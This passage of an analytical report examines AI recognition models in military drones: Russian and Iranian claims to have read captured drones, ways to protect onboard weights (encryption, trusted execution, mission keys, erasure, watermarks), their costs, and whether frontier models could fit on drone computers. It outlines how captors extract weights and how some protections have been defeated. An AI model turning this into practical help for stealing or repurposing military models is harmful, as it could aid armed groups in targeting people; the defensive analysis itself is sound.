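*Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Миронов, 2026) reports a bigger claim from 6 December, when Kuzyakin told the state news agency TASS that his centre had opened the Hornet's "brains". He said the engineers had used neural-network hacking algorithms and a flight simulator to put the drone into a "cybernetic sleep", in which it flew simulated missions, finding and destroying targets, until they fully understood how it worked. He also said they had accessed the protocols and data libraries that the Ukrainian army used.

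Part of this is quite plausible. Drone developers routinely test flight computers by connecting them to a simulator that supplies false camera and sensor data, and a captor with an intact Hornet could try the same without decrypting the weights. Gaining access to the protocols and libraries is a separate and larger claim, and "neural-network hacking algorithms" is too vague a phrase to help assess it. The December claim doesn't contradict the Ukrainian account from May, because Russia had seven months to work on the software and capture more drones.

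Kuzyakin has an interest in being believed, because the announcement advertises his centre and may unsettle the drone's makers and users. Life.ru's *Сон разума* (2026) adds that he described the study of foreign technology as an important part of developing highly autonomous Russian drones, and that his engineers wanted to learn from American mistakes as well as achievements. This gives him a believable reason to do the work, but also a reason to exaggerate its results. Vesti is state-owned, and Life.ru says on its own pages that it receives funding from Russia's digital ministry. Both repeat the same TASS interview, so they count as one source.

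In Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026), published later the same day, the military commentator Yuri Knutov predicts that the hack will let Russia copy American technology, including machine vision that the United States uses to study the surface of Mars. He expects engineers to adapt it to Russian military and space projects, and to retune jammers once they know the Hornet's frequencies. He is probably referring to optical odometry when he mentions Mars. NASA's rovers have used it since 2004, and NASA's engineers have published its principles. Russian engineers could also find the frequencies by examining the radio, without access to the AI. Kuzyakin himself said in June that the drone can navigate despite jamming.

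### What would prove the Hornet claim

The Russian reports describe no file, screenshot or recording that an outsider could check. The centre could show that it had read the Hornet's data by releasing part of a stored map or the list of target types, with enough detail for independent analysts to compare with known Hornet strikes. A video of a simulated flight would prove little, because anybody can make one without a Hornet.

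In a convincing test of whether the engineers could run the software, outside observers would choose pictures that the engineers had never seen, feed them to the Hornet's computer with its radio disconnected, and check whether it marked the right objects. To show that the centre could also copy the software, the engineers would run it on a second computer and get the same results from the same pictures.

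Russia is unlikely to agree to such a test, and the best evidence may come from Ukraine instead. Separately trained models end up with different weights, even if they do the same job. If Ukrainian investigators recovered a Russian drone whose weights exactly matched the Hornet's, they would know that somebody had copied the file. A partial match could show that Russian engineers had retrained the American model, which would be the first real evidence of a captor improving what it took. Swift Beat and Ukraine would have to make the comparison, since they hold the original, and they might prefer not to publish the result.

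### Iran's captures

Iran has captured at least two American unmanned vehicles that seemed valuable. Both cases show how the owner and the captor tend to talk about a loss, but they provide little evidence about copying AI.

On 8 September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had captured an American underwater drone at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian state media identified it as a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre autonomous vehicle made by the American firm Anduril. *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model* (Sutton, 2026) compared Iran's photograph with the known design and found that the rudders, flood holes and small transparent mast all matched. This is good evidence that the vehicle was a Dive-LD, but the photograph did not show what payload it carried.

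Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the US submarine drone they said they had captured one of America's "most modern, intelligent" submarines. According to *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026), a Pentagon spokesperson described it as an older model that had malfunctioned, had not collected sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. Each side had an interest in its own account. The Pentagon's statement also does not mention the autonomy software, which would matter most to someone who wanted to copy the vehicle's behaviour.

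Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* quotes an Iranian embassy's joke about an "unboxing ceremony by our reverse engineers". The embassy was joking about what Iran intends to do, and nothing in these reports shows that Iran has read or run anything from the vehicle.

In the older case, an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, came down in Iran in December 2011. Iran said its forces had taken control of the aircraft electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iranian television showed it largely intact. In April 2012 an Iranian general claimed that engineers had decoded its records. As proof, he said the drone had undergone maintenance in California and flown over Osama bin Laden's hideout in Pakistan. American officials were sceptical. In February 2013 Iranian television broadcast aerial footage that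 it said came from the drone's memory.

Iran displayed a copy of the RQ-170 in 2014 and later built smaller drones with a similar flying-wing shape. In February 2018, a little over six years after the capture, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, and the Israeli military said the drone's design was based on the RQ-170. Iran demonstrably copied the shape, which can be measured directly from the captured aircraft. Nobody has shown that the copies contain the original's software or match its sensors. The case is also a poor guide to how long copying an AI model would take, because the RQ-170 predates the current generation of onboard AI and a readable file of weights can be duplicated in seconds.

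### How far each captor got

| Machine and captor | Identifying parts | Reading data | Running software | Maintaining and improving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya, Ukraine | Shown; Nvidia confirmed the computer | Ukrainian officials give specifics but have published no files | No public claim | No public claim |
| V2U, Ukraine | Detailed Ukrainian reports | Ukraine reports over 100 gigabytes of visual data | No public claim | No public claim |
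| Hornet, Russia | Both sides say Russia opened it | Asserted by one Russian designer | Asserted by the same designer | Predicted by a Russian commentator |
| Dive-LD, Iran | A photograph shows possession | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| RQ-170, Iran | Iran displayed it and copied its shape | Asserted, with some footage | No evidence | No evidence |

Captors have identified the parts of captured drones, and this is the only claim with proof that doesn't depend on their word. The evidence that they have read a drone's data is the next strongest, because the Ukrainian account of the Molniya is specific, describes something technically easy and is partly backed by the photographs. The only evidence that anyone has run a captured drone's software is a single interview. Nobody in these cases has shown, or even clearly claimed, that they can maintain and improve the software.

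Kuzyakin has explained why that last step is so hard. *Эксперт Кузякин рассказал, как обновление прошивки поменяло беспилотники* (Алешин, 2026) reports that in November he compared drone software to a phone that gets updates and called the result "war by subscription". Someone who captures a drone gets only the version installed on it, without later updates. According to CSIS, the range at which Ukrainian drones recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, so someone who had copied an early model would have missed most of that progress. The Hornet's owners also learn from its flights. In October Kuzyakin said that Ukraine used Starlink satellite terminals on the drones to watch them work, which gives the developers information that no wreck contains. The commander of Zaporizhzhia's air defences told the New York Times that Russia was testing its drones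 to find and fix the system's mistakes.

A copied model that is no longer updated gradually gets worse at recognizing military vehicles as their appearance changes, which helps protect its owner. The owner has less protection when the targets are propane tanks and fuel pumps, which look the same from year to year. An old copy of the Molniya's recognition model could stay useful against them for a long time without maintenance.

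The captors in all five cases are states with their own drone programmes, and they can learn from a wreck without relying on its software. An armed group could find a fallen drone itself or get a copy from a sponsor. Sutton notes that Iran has already supplied at least two types of underwater drone to the Houthi movement in Yemen. If Iran did extract working software from a captured vehicle, it could pass that software on through the same channel.

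## Protecting a model inside a drone that can be captured

A drone's chip must be able to read the model to run it, and an enemy who captures the drone can keep the chip for as long as they like. Encryption alone doesn't solve this, because a drone that can decrypt its model in flight carries everything needed to decrypt it. Film and game companies face a similar problem because customers own the devices that play their products, and *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) borrows their term for the remedy, digital rights management.

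Captors also get a lot of practice at examining drones. *Що бачить російський дрон* (Матюшенко, 2026) describes a hidden Ukrainian workshop where specialists almost constantly analyse the construction, software and radio frequencies of Russian drones.

The protection a model needs depends on who captures the drone. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, classifies attackers by their access to a device. Some can only give it inputs and see its outputs, while others can control its software, measure its electrical behaviour while holding it, or open its chips in a laboratory. An armed group that picks up a drone may lack the skill to do much with it, whereas a state can examine it in a laboratory. Oesch and colleagues want every security claim to specify the attacker's time, equipment and number of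 captured devices.

### What each protection hides

Encrypted storage protects the weights only while the drone is switched off. Naskar tested a running Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, from the same product family as the Molniya's computer, and found that a user with full control of the operating system could recover every weight of three models.

Verified start-up stops a captor from loading a program that would extract the model from the chip, though it doesn't hide the model by itself. Before running a piece of software, the chip checks that it has a valid digital signature, which only the developer can produce. A good design also blocks older signed versions, which may have flaws the developer has since fixed. The check doesn't help if the approved software is flawed or malicious.

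An encryption key held inside the chip protects the model from someone who copies only the storage. A manufacturer can build the key into the processor where ordinary software cannot read it, or derive it from tiny random differences between chips, using what is called a physically unclonable function. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) uses these differences to let drones identify one another. An enemy who captures one drone has the real chip and can recover its secret, but learns nothing about the other drones' secrets. Once the loss is known, the ground station can add that drone to a list of drones that the rest of the fleet rejects.

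Giving each drone its own key limits the damage that a capture does to radio links, but it protects a model much less. If a thousand drones carry the same weights under different keys, the captor still needs to open only one. Developers could give each drone slightly different weights, which might make an attack prepared on one drone less effective against the next, but the captor would still have a working model that could, for example, recognise trucks. Developers could also lock the weights so that they work only with one chip's key. Oesch and colleagues describe one such scheme, from which other researchers later recovered information about the key without reading it directly.

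A trusted execution environment protects the weights from a captor who takes over the drone's software, as it does on a server. It is weaker against physical access, which matters more on a drone because a captor has the hardware. Researchers have defeated particular versions of two widely used designs by inducing hardware errors. Oesch and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that such an environment resists a captor unless its maker states which physical attacks they tested.

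Even with all these measures, a captured drone can still unlock its own model. A key issued for a single mission can prevent this. The crew keeps the model encrypted, loads the key shortly before launch and sets the chip to discard it after, say, an hour. Before sending the key, the crew's computer can require the chip to prove that it is running approved software, a check called attestation. Once the chip has discarded the key, whoever finds the drone can't read the model. But the key itself doesn't expire, so anyone who copied it before then can still decrypt the file. The protection therefore depends on the chip keeping the key secret during the flight, and on a clock that the captor can't stop.

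Erasure removes the key in response to an event instead of a time limit. The chip has to erase only the key, which may be just 32 bytes long, not the whole model. Some chips already have voltage and temperature sensors that trigger erasure when they detect tampering. Detecting that the drone has been lost is harder, because jamming and capture can both cut its link to the operator. A drone that erased its key whenever the link failed would lose its onboard model under jamming, when it needs the model most. Oesch and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can set off the tamper alarm may be able to shut the device down at a critical moment.

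The surest protection is to keep the most valuable model offboard, since a captor cannot extract a model the drone never carried. The drone then needs a link, and fibre-optic cable provides one that an enemy cannot jam. Drones that trail such a cable now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). A cable that carries video to a pilot could also carry it to a computer beside the pilot that runs the recognition model. This wouldn't help the Molniya, which flew without a link, or a Hornet 100 kilometres behind the front. Drones like these benefit most from an onboard model, and they come down where the enemy can collect them.

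Drone makers do not seem to use key-storage chips or trusted execution environments routinely. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Abdulhadi et al., 2025) found both in wide use elsewhere, but said drone designers still needed to consider them.

### One drone, from launch to capture

Suppose a crew launches a drone carrying a 20-megabyte recognition model at 9:00. At 9:25 the drone comes down in a field with its computer intact, and by 10:30 an enemy soldier has brought it to a workshop.

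If a captured drone has no protection, a workshop can copy the model's weights and put them on a hundred other computers within a day. It can also read any maps, flight logs and target lists on the drone. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators had much the same access to the Molniya's unencrypted module.

If encrypted storage is a drone's only protection, a workshop that captures the drone can copy the model file but can't read it. However, the drone has to start without anyone typing in a password, so the key is somewhere on board, and the drone decrypts its model when the workshop switches it on. The workshop may then be able to feed it pictures and record its answers, much as a Russian designer claims to have done with the Hornet. Extracting the weights takes more skill. An untrained individual might get stuck here, but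 a state workshop that examines captured drones every day probably wouldn't.

If the crew used a mission key that expired at 10:00 and the drone reaches the workshop at 10:30, nobody there can open the model file without the key. The drone might still fly, but it can no longer recognise anything. Its airframe, camera, radio and computer are still useful as spare parts. If the crew had set the key to last until noon in case the launch was delayed, the workshop would have had a working model for an hour and a half.

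The mission key protects only what the crew encrypted with it. If the maps and flight logs are in an unencrypted folder, the finder can read them in all three cases.

### What protection costs in speed and memory

A trusted execution environment on a small device has little memory and computing power. *MirageNet* (2026) notes that moving data into it for decryption also takes time, so designers keep most of the model outside. Reserving more protected memory leaves less for everything else. In Naskar's example, a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory reserves 2 for protected models. The weights of a 20-megabyte drone model would take up only 1% of that, so memory is a bigger obstacle for larger vision models.

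Protecting the weights can also slow the model down. *TEE-X* (2026) runs large vision models inside the protected area of a small device. Using the graphics chip could expose the weights, so the system runs the models on the general-purpose processor, which is usually much slower at this work. More efficient code recovers some of the speed, and compressing the weights reduces the amount of protected memory the system needs.

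*Amulet* (2025) disguises a model's weights mathematically so that the graphics chip can still compute with them in ordinary memory. The protected area is used only before and after each run. The paper includes a proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals. Even if that holds in practice, it would not prevent distillation from a captured drone that still works.

Oesch and colleagues warn about schemes that protect only some of a model's layers. If the developer adapted a public model, an attacker can download that model and use it to help work out the private part. This matters for drones because their developers often build on open-source vision software. Oesch and colleagues recommend choosing what to protect based on what is secret rather than on which layers are easiest to hide.

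Another option is to encrypt the working memory. Existing systems encrypt it in 4,096-byte pages, so a chip that needs only 128 bytes of the model must fetch the whole page, moving 32 times as much data as necessary. The overhead is smaller for larger pieces. Naskar's Tessera design decrypts 64 bytes at a time while the chip waits for the data to arrive. On a Jetson AGX Orin, Naskar measured about 12 nanoseconds for decryption and 39 for memory access, so decryption can finish during the memory access. The projected loss of memory speed is 1.6%.

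Nobody has built a Tessera chip, and the projection leaves out some of the delays in real memory. Naskar also excludes attackers who open the chip, induce errors in it or measure its emissions, all of which a state laboratory might try. Masking, which splits every sensitive value into random parts, can make measurements of emissions less revealing. Oesch and colleagues cite designs in which masking raised the product of chip area and delay by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4, an increase few makers of cheap drones could accept. Protection against a captor who controls only the software could therefore come to add almost no overhead, but protection against a well-equipped laboratory still adds a lot.

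### Disabling code in Ukrainian drones

According to Russian reports from 2025, Ukraine has also tried to make captured drones risky to handle. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* quotes the Telegram channel of a Russian project that trains drone operators. The channel said that some Ukrainian drones contained code that burned out the USB port of any computer connected to them, and that others blocked every attempt to install new software. It also said that hidden code in a third group let Ukrainians take control of the drone or find its operator once a Russian crew flew it.

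Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* summarises an analysis by Vikram Mittal, who thinks the malware on Ukrainian drones is meant to prevent Russians from studying and reusing them, and to expose crews who try. The public evidence is thin. It includes a Reddit post with a video, which Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* describes as apparently Russian in origin. The Russian channel had a reason to be accurate, since it was warning Russian operators. But damaged electronics can also ruin a USB port, and operators may have blamed a virus for an ordinary fault. Ukraine benefits if Russian crews become afraid to plug the drones in, whether or not the reports are accurate.

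None of these reports mentions a recognition model. The drones were first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live camera image, and the Russians wanted to fly them again. Code that blocks new software protects the drone from reuse, but it does not encrypt the files inside. It may also become less effective, because the channel was already advising readers on how to handle captured drones more carefully. Such code helps a model's owner mainly by delaying whoever captures the drone.

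### The American anti-tamper rules

American policy also aims for delay. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive last amended in 2020, defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical information in US weapons. The directive covers exported weapons as well as those American forces use. Officials must confirm that a system with such information meets the requirements before it leaves the country. Each part of the department must also have someone independent of the programme evaluate the protection.

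The directive calls for cost-effective anti-tamper measures only "when warranted", depending on how harmful a compromise would be and how exposed the system is likely to be. An attack drone is about as exposed as a weapon can be, but the harm is harder to judge. The directive was written before the current use of onboard AI and doesn't mention models, so each programme must decide whether a file of weights counts as critical information.

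Military programmes have struggled before to decide which technology to protect and how much protection it needs. In 2004 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the definition of a critical technology was subjective and that anti-tamper work could disrupt a programme's budget and schedule, especially if it started late. In 2008 the GAO added that managers lacked the tools to judge how much protection they needed, so they risked choosing too little or too much. These findings are old, but a model that changes every few weeks makes the judgement even harder.

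Recent policy on small drones prioritizes speed and low price. In the memo *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and should be cheap and consumable. He ordered the services to change or delete internal policies that overregulate these drones. The memo does not mention anti-tamper protection.

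In January 2026 the Department of the Army (2026) acknowledged that buying networked small drones rapidly and in bulk would mean accepting more cybersecurity risk. Its guidance lets commanders use drones without the usual security authorisation if the drones stay off military networks. Commanders must ensure that data stored on the drones is protected, but most of the guidance is about protecting the network from insecure drones. Keeping a drone off the network does not stop a captor from reading its memory.

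The Army checks its suppliers. SpiderOak's company announcement, *Blue UAS Recognized Assessor to deliver supply chain and cybersecurity evaluations*, describes work to assess several vendors' supply chains, resilience to cyberattack and compliance with government requirements. Those checks could include protection of the model, but the announcement does not list it.

### Marks that identify a copy

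If protection fails, an owner may still be able to prove where a copied model came from by using a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the owner. Developers can embed a pattern in the weights or train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, such as pictures. To check for a pattern in the weights, the owner must be able to read the suspected copy. Checking the answers to secret inputs requires only a working machine, so investigators who recovered an enemy drone could show it the secret pictures even if its files were encrypted.

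A watermark shared by every copy of a model identifies who made it, but not who lost it. To find the source, the owner must give each drone, contractor or ally a version with its own fingerprint. One fingerprint per contractor or ally may be enough to trace leaks. If a contractor kept a recognition model after its contract ended and the model later turned up in another country's drones, the fingerprint could show which copy had leaked.

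Oesch and colleagues list several ways a mark can fail. Further training, removing parts of the model, or distillation can erase it. Someone who compares several copies can expose it by finding where they differ, and it can point to an innocent party. Even a perfect mark does not stop anyone from using the model. An armed group has little to fear from proof that its model is stolen, but a contractor or ally that wants to keep receiving models has much to lose.

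### Whether a cheap drone is worth protecting

Ukraine used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. At that scale, even a small added cost per drone becomes large. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a plan to cut the price of an attack drone from $5,000 to $2,300 as the number ordered in each phase rises from 30,000 to 150,000. Protection that added a hypothetical $50 to each drone would cost $7.5 million in the largest phase, enough to buy about 3,260 more drones. The Department of War (2026) announces its prices in advance, so a manufacturer that adds protection cannot simply charge more for it.

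Many small processors already include a trusted execution environment and verified start-up, so the parts may cost little or nothing extra. The larger expense would be the people and systems that issue keys and keep drones working. For example, locking a model to one chip complicates field repair, because a crew that replaces a broken computer also needs a new key or a new copy of the model. Hegseth's memo calls for troops to assemble drones from commercial parts with interchangeable software, and crews near the front presumably reuse whatever still works.

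Delivering keys is difficult too. A 2025 presentation from CAE Community explains that security systems designed for office networks do not work well at the front, where links are weak or missing. Crews could load keys in advance, but the enemy might then capture them along with the launch site. A central service for issuing keys can also fail. Russian crews used "1001", modified software for Chinese-made DJI drones that its makers distributed in a more controlled way than a public release, according to Tufts University. Euromaidan Press' *UK tech is protecting Ukrainian drones from Russian hackers in real-time* reports that Ukrainian hackers claimed in February 2024 to have broken into the servers that supplied updates for such software. The attack only slowed the updates for a while, but it could have grounded the drones if every flight had needed a fresh key from those servers.

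Mistaken lockouts are probably the drawback that commanders would find hardest to accept. If a security check wrongly disabled 1% of 200,000 drones, the army would lose the use of 2,000 drones a month. Oesch and colleagues warn that quarantining a healthy drone can do as much harm as an attack. They recommend deciding beforehand what a device may keep doing when nobody can verify it.

An army has less reason to accept these drawbacks if the captured model soon becomes outdated. Hegseth's memo calls for collecting data each day and retraining models each night. Unmanned Systems Technology's *DIU contract advances rapid edge AI retraining for counter drone systems* (2026) describes an American contract to demonstrate retraining on the device, with a new model ready within hours instead of weeks. That project is for counter-drone systems, but the same approach could shorten the useful life of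 a captured drone model. However, the device must hold the data it learns from, so a captor who opened it might get recent training images as well as the weights. Those images would help the captor keep the model up to date.

Protection can still delay the enemy long enough to be useful. If it cut the share of launches that leave the enemy with a readable computer from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, it would take about 30,000 launches instead of 300 to give the enemy a 95% chance of getting one. With 200,000 launches a month, and one drone in 20 carrying the same model, that would take about three months instead of a day. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times. The estimate treats each launch as an independent chance, so it overstates the delay if the enemy finds a method that opens every drone of that type.

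An army can reasonably leave a cheap drone without expensive protection if its model is easy to replace and the enemy already has something similar. It has much less reason to leave out encryption and verified start-up when the chip already supports them. Even an enemy with no use for the model in its own drones could study a readable copy to develop camouflage or other tricks that fool the rest of the fleet. Oesch and colleagues note that such tricks often work against other models trained for the same task.

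The army's calculation also leaves out harm to other people. An armed group that obtains a captured model years later may use it against people other than the army that lost it. Frequent retraining won't protect them if the old version still recognises fuel tanks. Neither the army nor the manufacturer has much reason to pay to prevent that harm, so a government that wants to reduce the risk would have to require protection in the drones it buys and exports.

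## Whether the models fit on cheap onboard computers

Someone who has a readable copy of a model still needs a computer to run it. A computer on a drone must hold the model's weights in memory, answer in time to be useful, and leave enough battery power for the motors. A small recognition model easily meets these requirements, while a frontier model falls far short of them. Small language models fit in memory but answer slowly.

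### How much memory a model needs

A simple rule gives the memory that a model's weights take up:

bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

The division by eight converts bits into bytes. Quantisation reduces the second number, often from 16 bits to 4.

| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision model | 10 million | 16 | 20 megabytes |
| Small language model | 8 billion | 4 | 4 gigabytes |
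| Frontier model | 1 trillion (assumed) | 4 | 500 gigabytes |

Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, so the trillion is only a round figure. The frontier model in this table needs 25,000 times as much memory as the vision model, so the conclusion would hold even if the true number were several times higher or lower.

The rule gives a minimum, since a running model also needs memory for intermediate results. In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory small language models used on a desktop Mac. The rule predicts 3.5 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion 4-bit weights, but the model used up to 4.9. The robotics board in the same study offers about 5.6 gigabytes in total, so that model would leave little memory for the drone's other software.

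Quantisation can also make a model much less accurate. On a test of drone decisions, going from 16 bits to 4 lowered one model's score by 1.25 percentage points and another's by 20. Someone who compresses a copied model to make it fit therefore has to retest it to see how much of its ability is left.

Many large language models use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the weights to produce each token. This saves computing time but not memory. One model in *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) uses 1.3 billion weights per token, but the computer has to hold all 6.9 billion because the next token may need different ones.

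### What a drone can carry

*Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026) measured the power that several small computers drew while running language models. The table combines those results with specifications from NVIDIA, which makes the Jetson module that Ukrainian investigators found in the Molniya. The last column shows how many weights would fit if they filled the whole memory at half a byte each, so the practical limits are lower.

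| Computer | Memory for models | Power draw | Most weights it could hold at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5Stack LLM module | About 3 GB | About 1.4 W | 6 billion |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with an AI accelerator | 8 GB | About 6 W | 16 billion |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 8 GB, shared with other software | 7–25 W | 16 billion |
| Top Jetson Thor module | 128 GB, shared with other software | 40–130 W | 256 billion |

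The 500-gigabyte model would need four of the top modules, which would leave 12 gigabytes for everything else. The four modules would draw 520 watts at full power. Renney and colleagues put the energy a drone can store at 90 to 260 watt-hours per kilogram of battery, so half an hour of computing would take between 1 and 2.9 kilograms of battery. That is a heavy load even for the Hornet, which weighs about 15 kilograms in total. A Jetson Orin Nano drawing 13 watts would need only 25 to 72 grams of battery for half an hour.

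The computers also add weight and bulk. By NVIDIA's dimensions, the Thor developer kit takes up about 1.6 litres, more than nine times the volume of the Orin Nano kit. A finished drone could do without some of the kit's cooling and connectors, but a powerful chip still needs packaging. Miller and Lohn (2023) wrote in *Onboard AI* that packaging can make such a chip ten times heavier.

The next generation of cheap modules will be faster but will not hold larger models. NVIDIA (2026) announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2 in August and expects to release it in the first half of 2027. It should run models twice as fast as the current version but still has 8 gigabytes of memory. The company also plans to release two mid-range modules, with 16 and 32 gigabytes, in early 2027. The larger could hold at most 64 billion weights at 4 bits, about a sixteenth of the assumed frontier model.

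### How fast the model answers

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. In NVIDIA's own tests, the Orin Nano Super ran a standard image classifier at 158 pictures a second, or about 6 milliseconds each. A detector takes more work because it has to locate objects as well as name them, but a model with 10 million weights should still keep up. More flexible vision models are much slower. Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever object the user describes in words, processed about 6 pictures a second.

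Small models used to be much less accurate than large ones. In 2023, Miller and Lohn compared two versions of a popular detector on a standard benchmark. The largest scored about 57% but needed hardware too big for a small drone. The smallest could run on hardware that a small drone can carry, but it scored 38.7%. These figures are old and come from general photographs rather than images of military targets, but developers still have to balance accuracy against speed.

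Language models have a different speed limit. They produce one token at a time, and for each one the processor has to read the weights from memory again. This gives a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The Orin Nano Super's processor can read 102 gigabytes of data from memory each second. This rate, called memory bandwidth, limits a 4-gigabyte model to at most about 25 tokens a second. NVIDIA measured 19 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion weights. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) also found in tests that memory bandwidth limits this computer when it writes long answers.

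The rule gives only an upper limit, and actual speeds can be far lower. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the limit is about 136 tokens a second, but Renney and colleagues measured only 9 to 10 on the same type of computer. Their figure includes the wait for the first token. They also used general-purpose software, whereas NVIDIA had an incentive to choose software that showed its product at its best.

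A drone flying at 20 metres a second has one second to avoid a power line that its camera detects 20 metres ahead, and turning takes part of that second. At 19 tokens a second, a language model would need just over a second to write a 20-token warning, even if it could process the picture instantly. A small vision model could process about 30 pictures in that time.

Even very short answers can take several seconds. When Michelson and colleagues asked models to reply with a single letter, the median time on the robotics board was 4.0 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 6.3 seconds for one with 2.6 billion. The models presumably spent most of that time reading the description of the situation, which depends more on the processor's speed at arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. At 20 metres a second, the drone would fly 80 metres before the smaller model answered and about 125 metres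 before the larger one did.

These delays matter less for the decisions the test covered, such as whether to continue a search, return to base or ask for help. A separate flight controller keeps the drone stable in the meantime. Small models also did fairly well at these decisions. The best one, with 4 billion weights, answered 77.65% of the questions correctly on the Mac, compared with 83.55% for the best large model in the benchmark's original tests. But answering multiple-choice questions about written scenarios is much easier than understanding a battlefield through a camera.

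Fitting in memory doesn't guarantee that a model will run, either. Michelson and colleagues tried to move four models of the best-performing type to the board, and only one could answer questions there. The obstacles included operations the board's software didn't support, numerical errors after conversion, and a limit on the size of any single block of memory. The working model took about 17 times as long on the board as on the Mac.

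Energy is a smaller problem than time for models of this size. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi used an average of 40 to 212 joules per answer, depending on the model and processor. A 100-watt-hour battery stores 360,000 joules, so even a 212-joule answer would use only about 0.06% of it.

### When frontier-level models might fit

GovAI's study addresses this question most directly. It compares the ability and speed of general-purpose models with those of human drone operators, and the computing power the models need with the size, weight and power that different drones can support. It also uses trends in model efficiency to forecast when models as capable as today's frontier models could fit on a drone.

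GovAI finds that reliability, as well as memory and speed, is an obstacle for frontier models. These models can make complex decisions in context, but they haven't yet proven dependable when conditions vary. Smaller models respond quickly but can't handle many of the complicated decisions on a real battlefield.

GovAI forecasts that it will take at least one to three years before equally capable models fit on most drones. This assumes that drone hardware limits stay roughly the same and that models keep becoming more efficient at the current rate. The forecast covers only whether a drone could carry such a model. The model would also have to become faster and better at flying missions to be useful in combat.

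Shrinking the 500-gigabyte model in the example to 8 gigabytes means halving its memory about six times. To do that in one to three years, developers would have to halve the memory needed for a given level of ability every two to six months. For a drone with a 32-gigabyte module, about four halvings would be enough, or one every three to nine months. One year therefore looks optimistic for the cheapest drones and more plausible for larger ones.

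NVIDIA's robotics chief, Deepu Talla, said in August 2026 that "small and medium frontier models" had caught up in accuracy with the largest ones of the year before. If that is right, the model size needed for a given accuracy is falling quickly. But Talla was announcing a product that the claim helps promote, and a medium-sized frontier model may still be far too big for 8 gigabytes of memory.

The forecast is about future models that match today's best ones, not about existing models getting smaller. A 500-gigabyte file stolen in 2026 will still be 500 gigabytes in 2029. To put the model's abilities on a drone, the thief would have to compress it drastically or distil it into a much smaller model. Either would take expertise and computing power, and by then other developers may have released small models that are just as good.

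GovAI expects militaries to run their most sophisticated autonomy offboard first, or onboard a small number of large and expensive drones. It adds that frontier companies put little effort into running their models outside data centres, and may refuse to let militaries use them locally in combat zones because someone could steal the weights. If the companies do allow local use, a model derived from their best work could be recovered from a downed drone, like any other drone software.

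### Running the model somewhere else

Keeping a model offboard protects it from capture and lets it run on a computer that is as large and uses as much power as its owner can afford. The drone only has to send video and sensor readings and receive commands.

Frontier models can already control drones. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested whether these models could find and follow a target with a flying drone. *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model to pass Andon Labs' drone benchmark in September 2026. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes software that let 22 models command drones through a server in more than 1,000 simulated flights and 27 real ones. It concludes that a model has no clock, so other software must keep track of time during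 the mission.

Larger models are also better at planning routes. In *Contextualized Autonomous Drone Navigation using LLMs Deployed in Edge-Cloud Computing* (2025), models with more than 70 billion weights passed all five tests. At 4 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 35 gigabytes, which is slightly too much for NVIDIA's planned 32-gigabyte module but fits easily on a server.

At short range, the link adds little delay. Gorpynich (2026), in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, connected Anthropic's model to a toy drone over Wi-Fi and measured 51 milliseconds for a status request and its reply. A model that takes several seconds to respond would add far more delay. The bigger weakness is that the drone loses its guidance when the link fails. Miller and Lohn point out that if a shared computing hub is destroyed or loses contact, none of the devices that rely on it can use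 their AI. An enemy may also intercept or manipulate the signals, or use them to locate the people sending them.

An individual or armed group with a stolen frontier model would have to set up such a hub themselves, with a server that has hundreds of gigabytes of memory and a connection to every drone. The connection would have to be long if they kept the server somewhere safe, but moving the server closer to the drones would make it easier for an enemy to find.

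Developers can also combine the two approaches. A small onboard model handles obstacles and tracking, while a large offboard model gives occasional instructions such as "search the next valley". If the link fails, the drone can finish its last instruction or return, but it gets no new ones. GovAI expects militaries to use such a mixture. This setup suits reconnaissance better than a long flight into heavy jamming, where the drone would rely on its small model most of the way.

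### Which drones can run their owner's software

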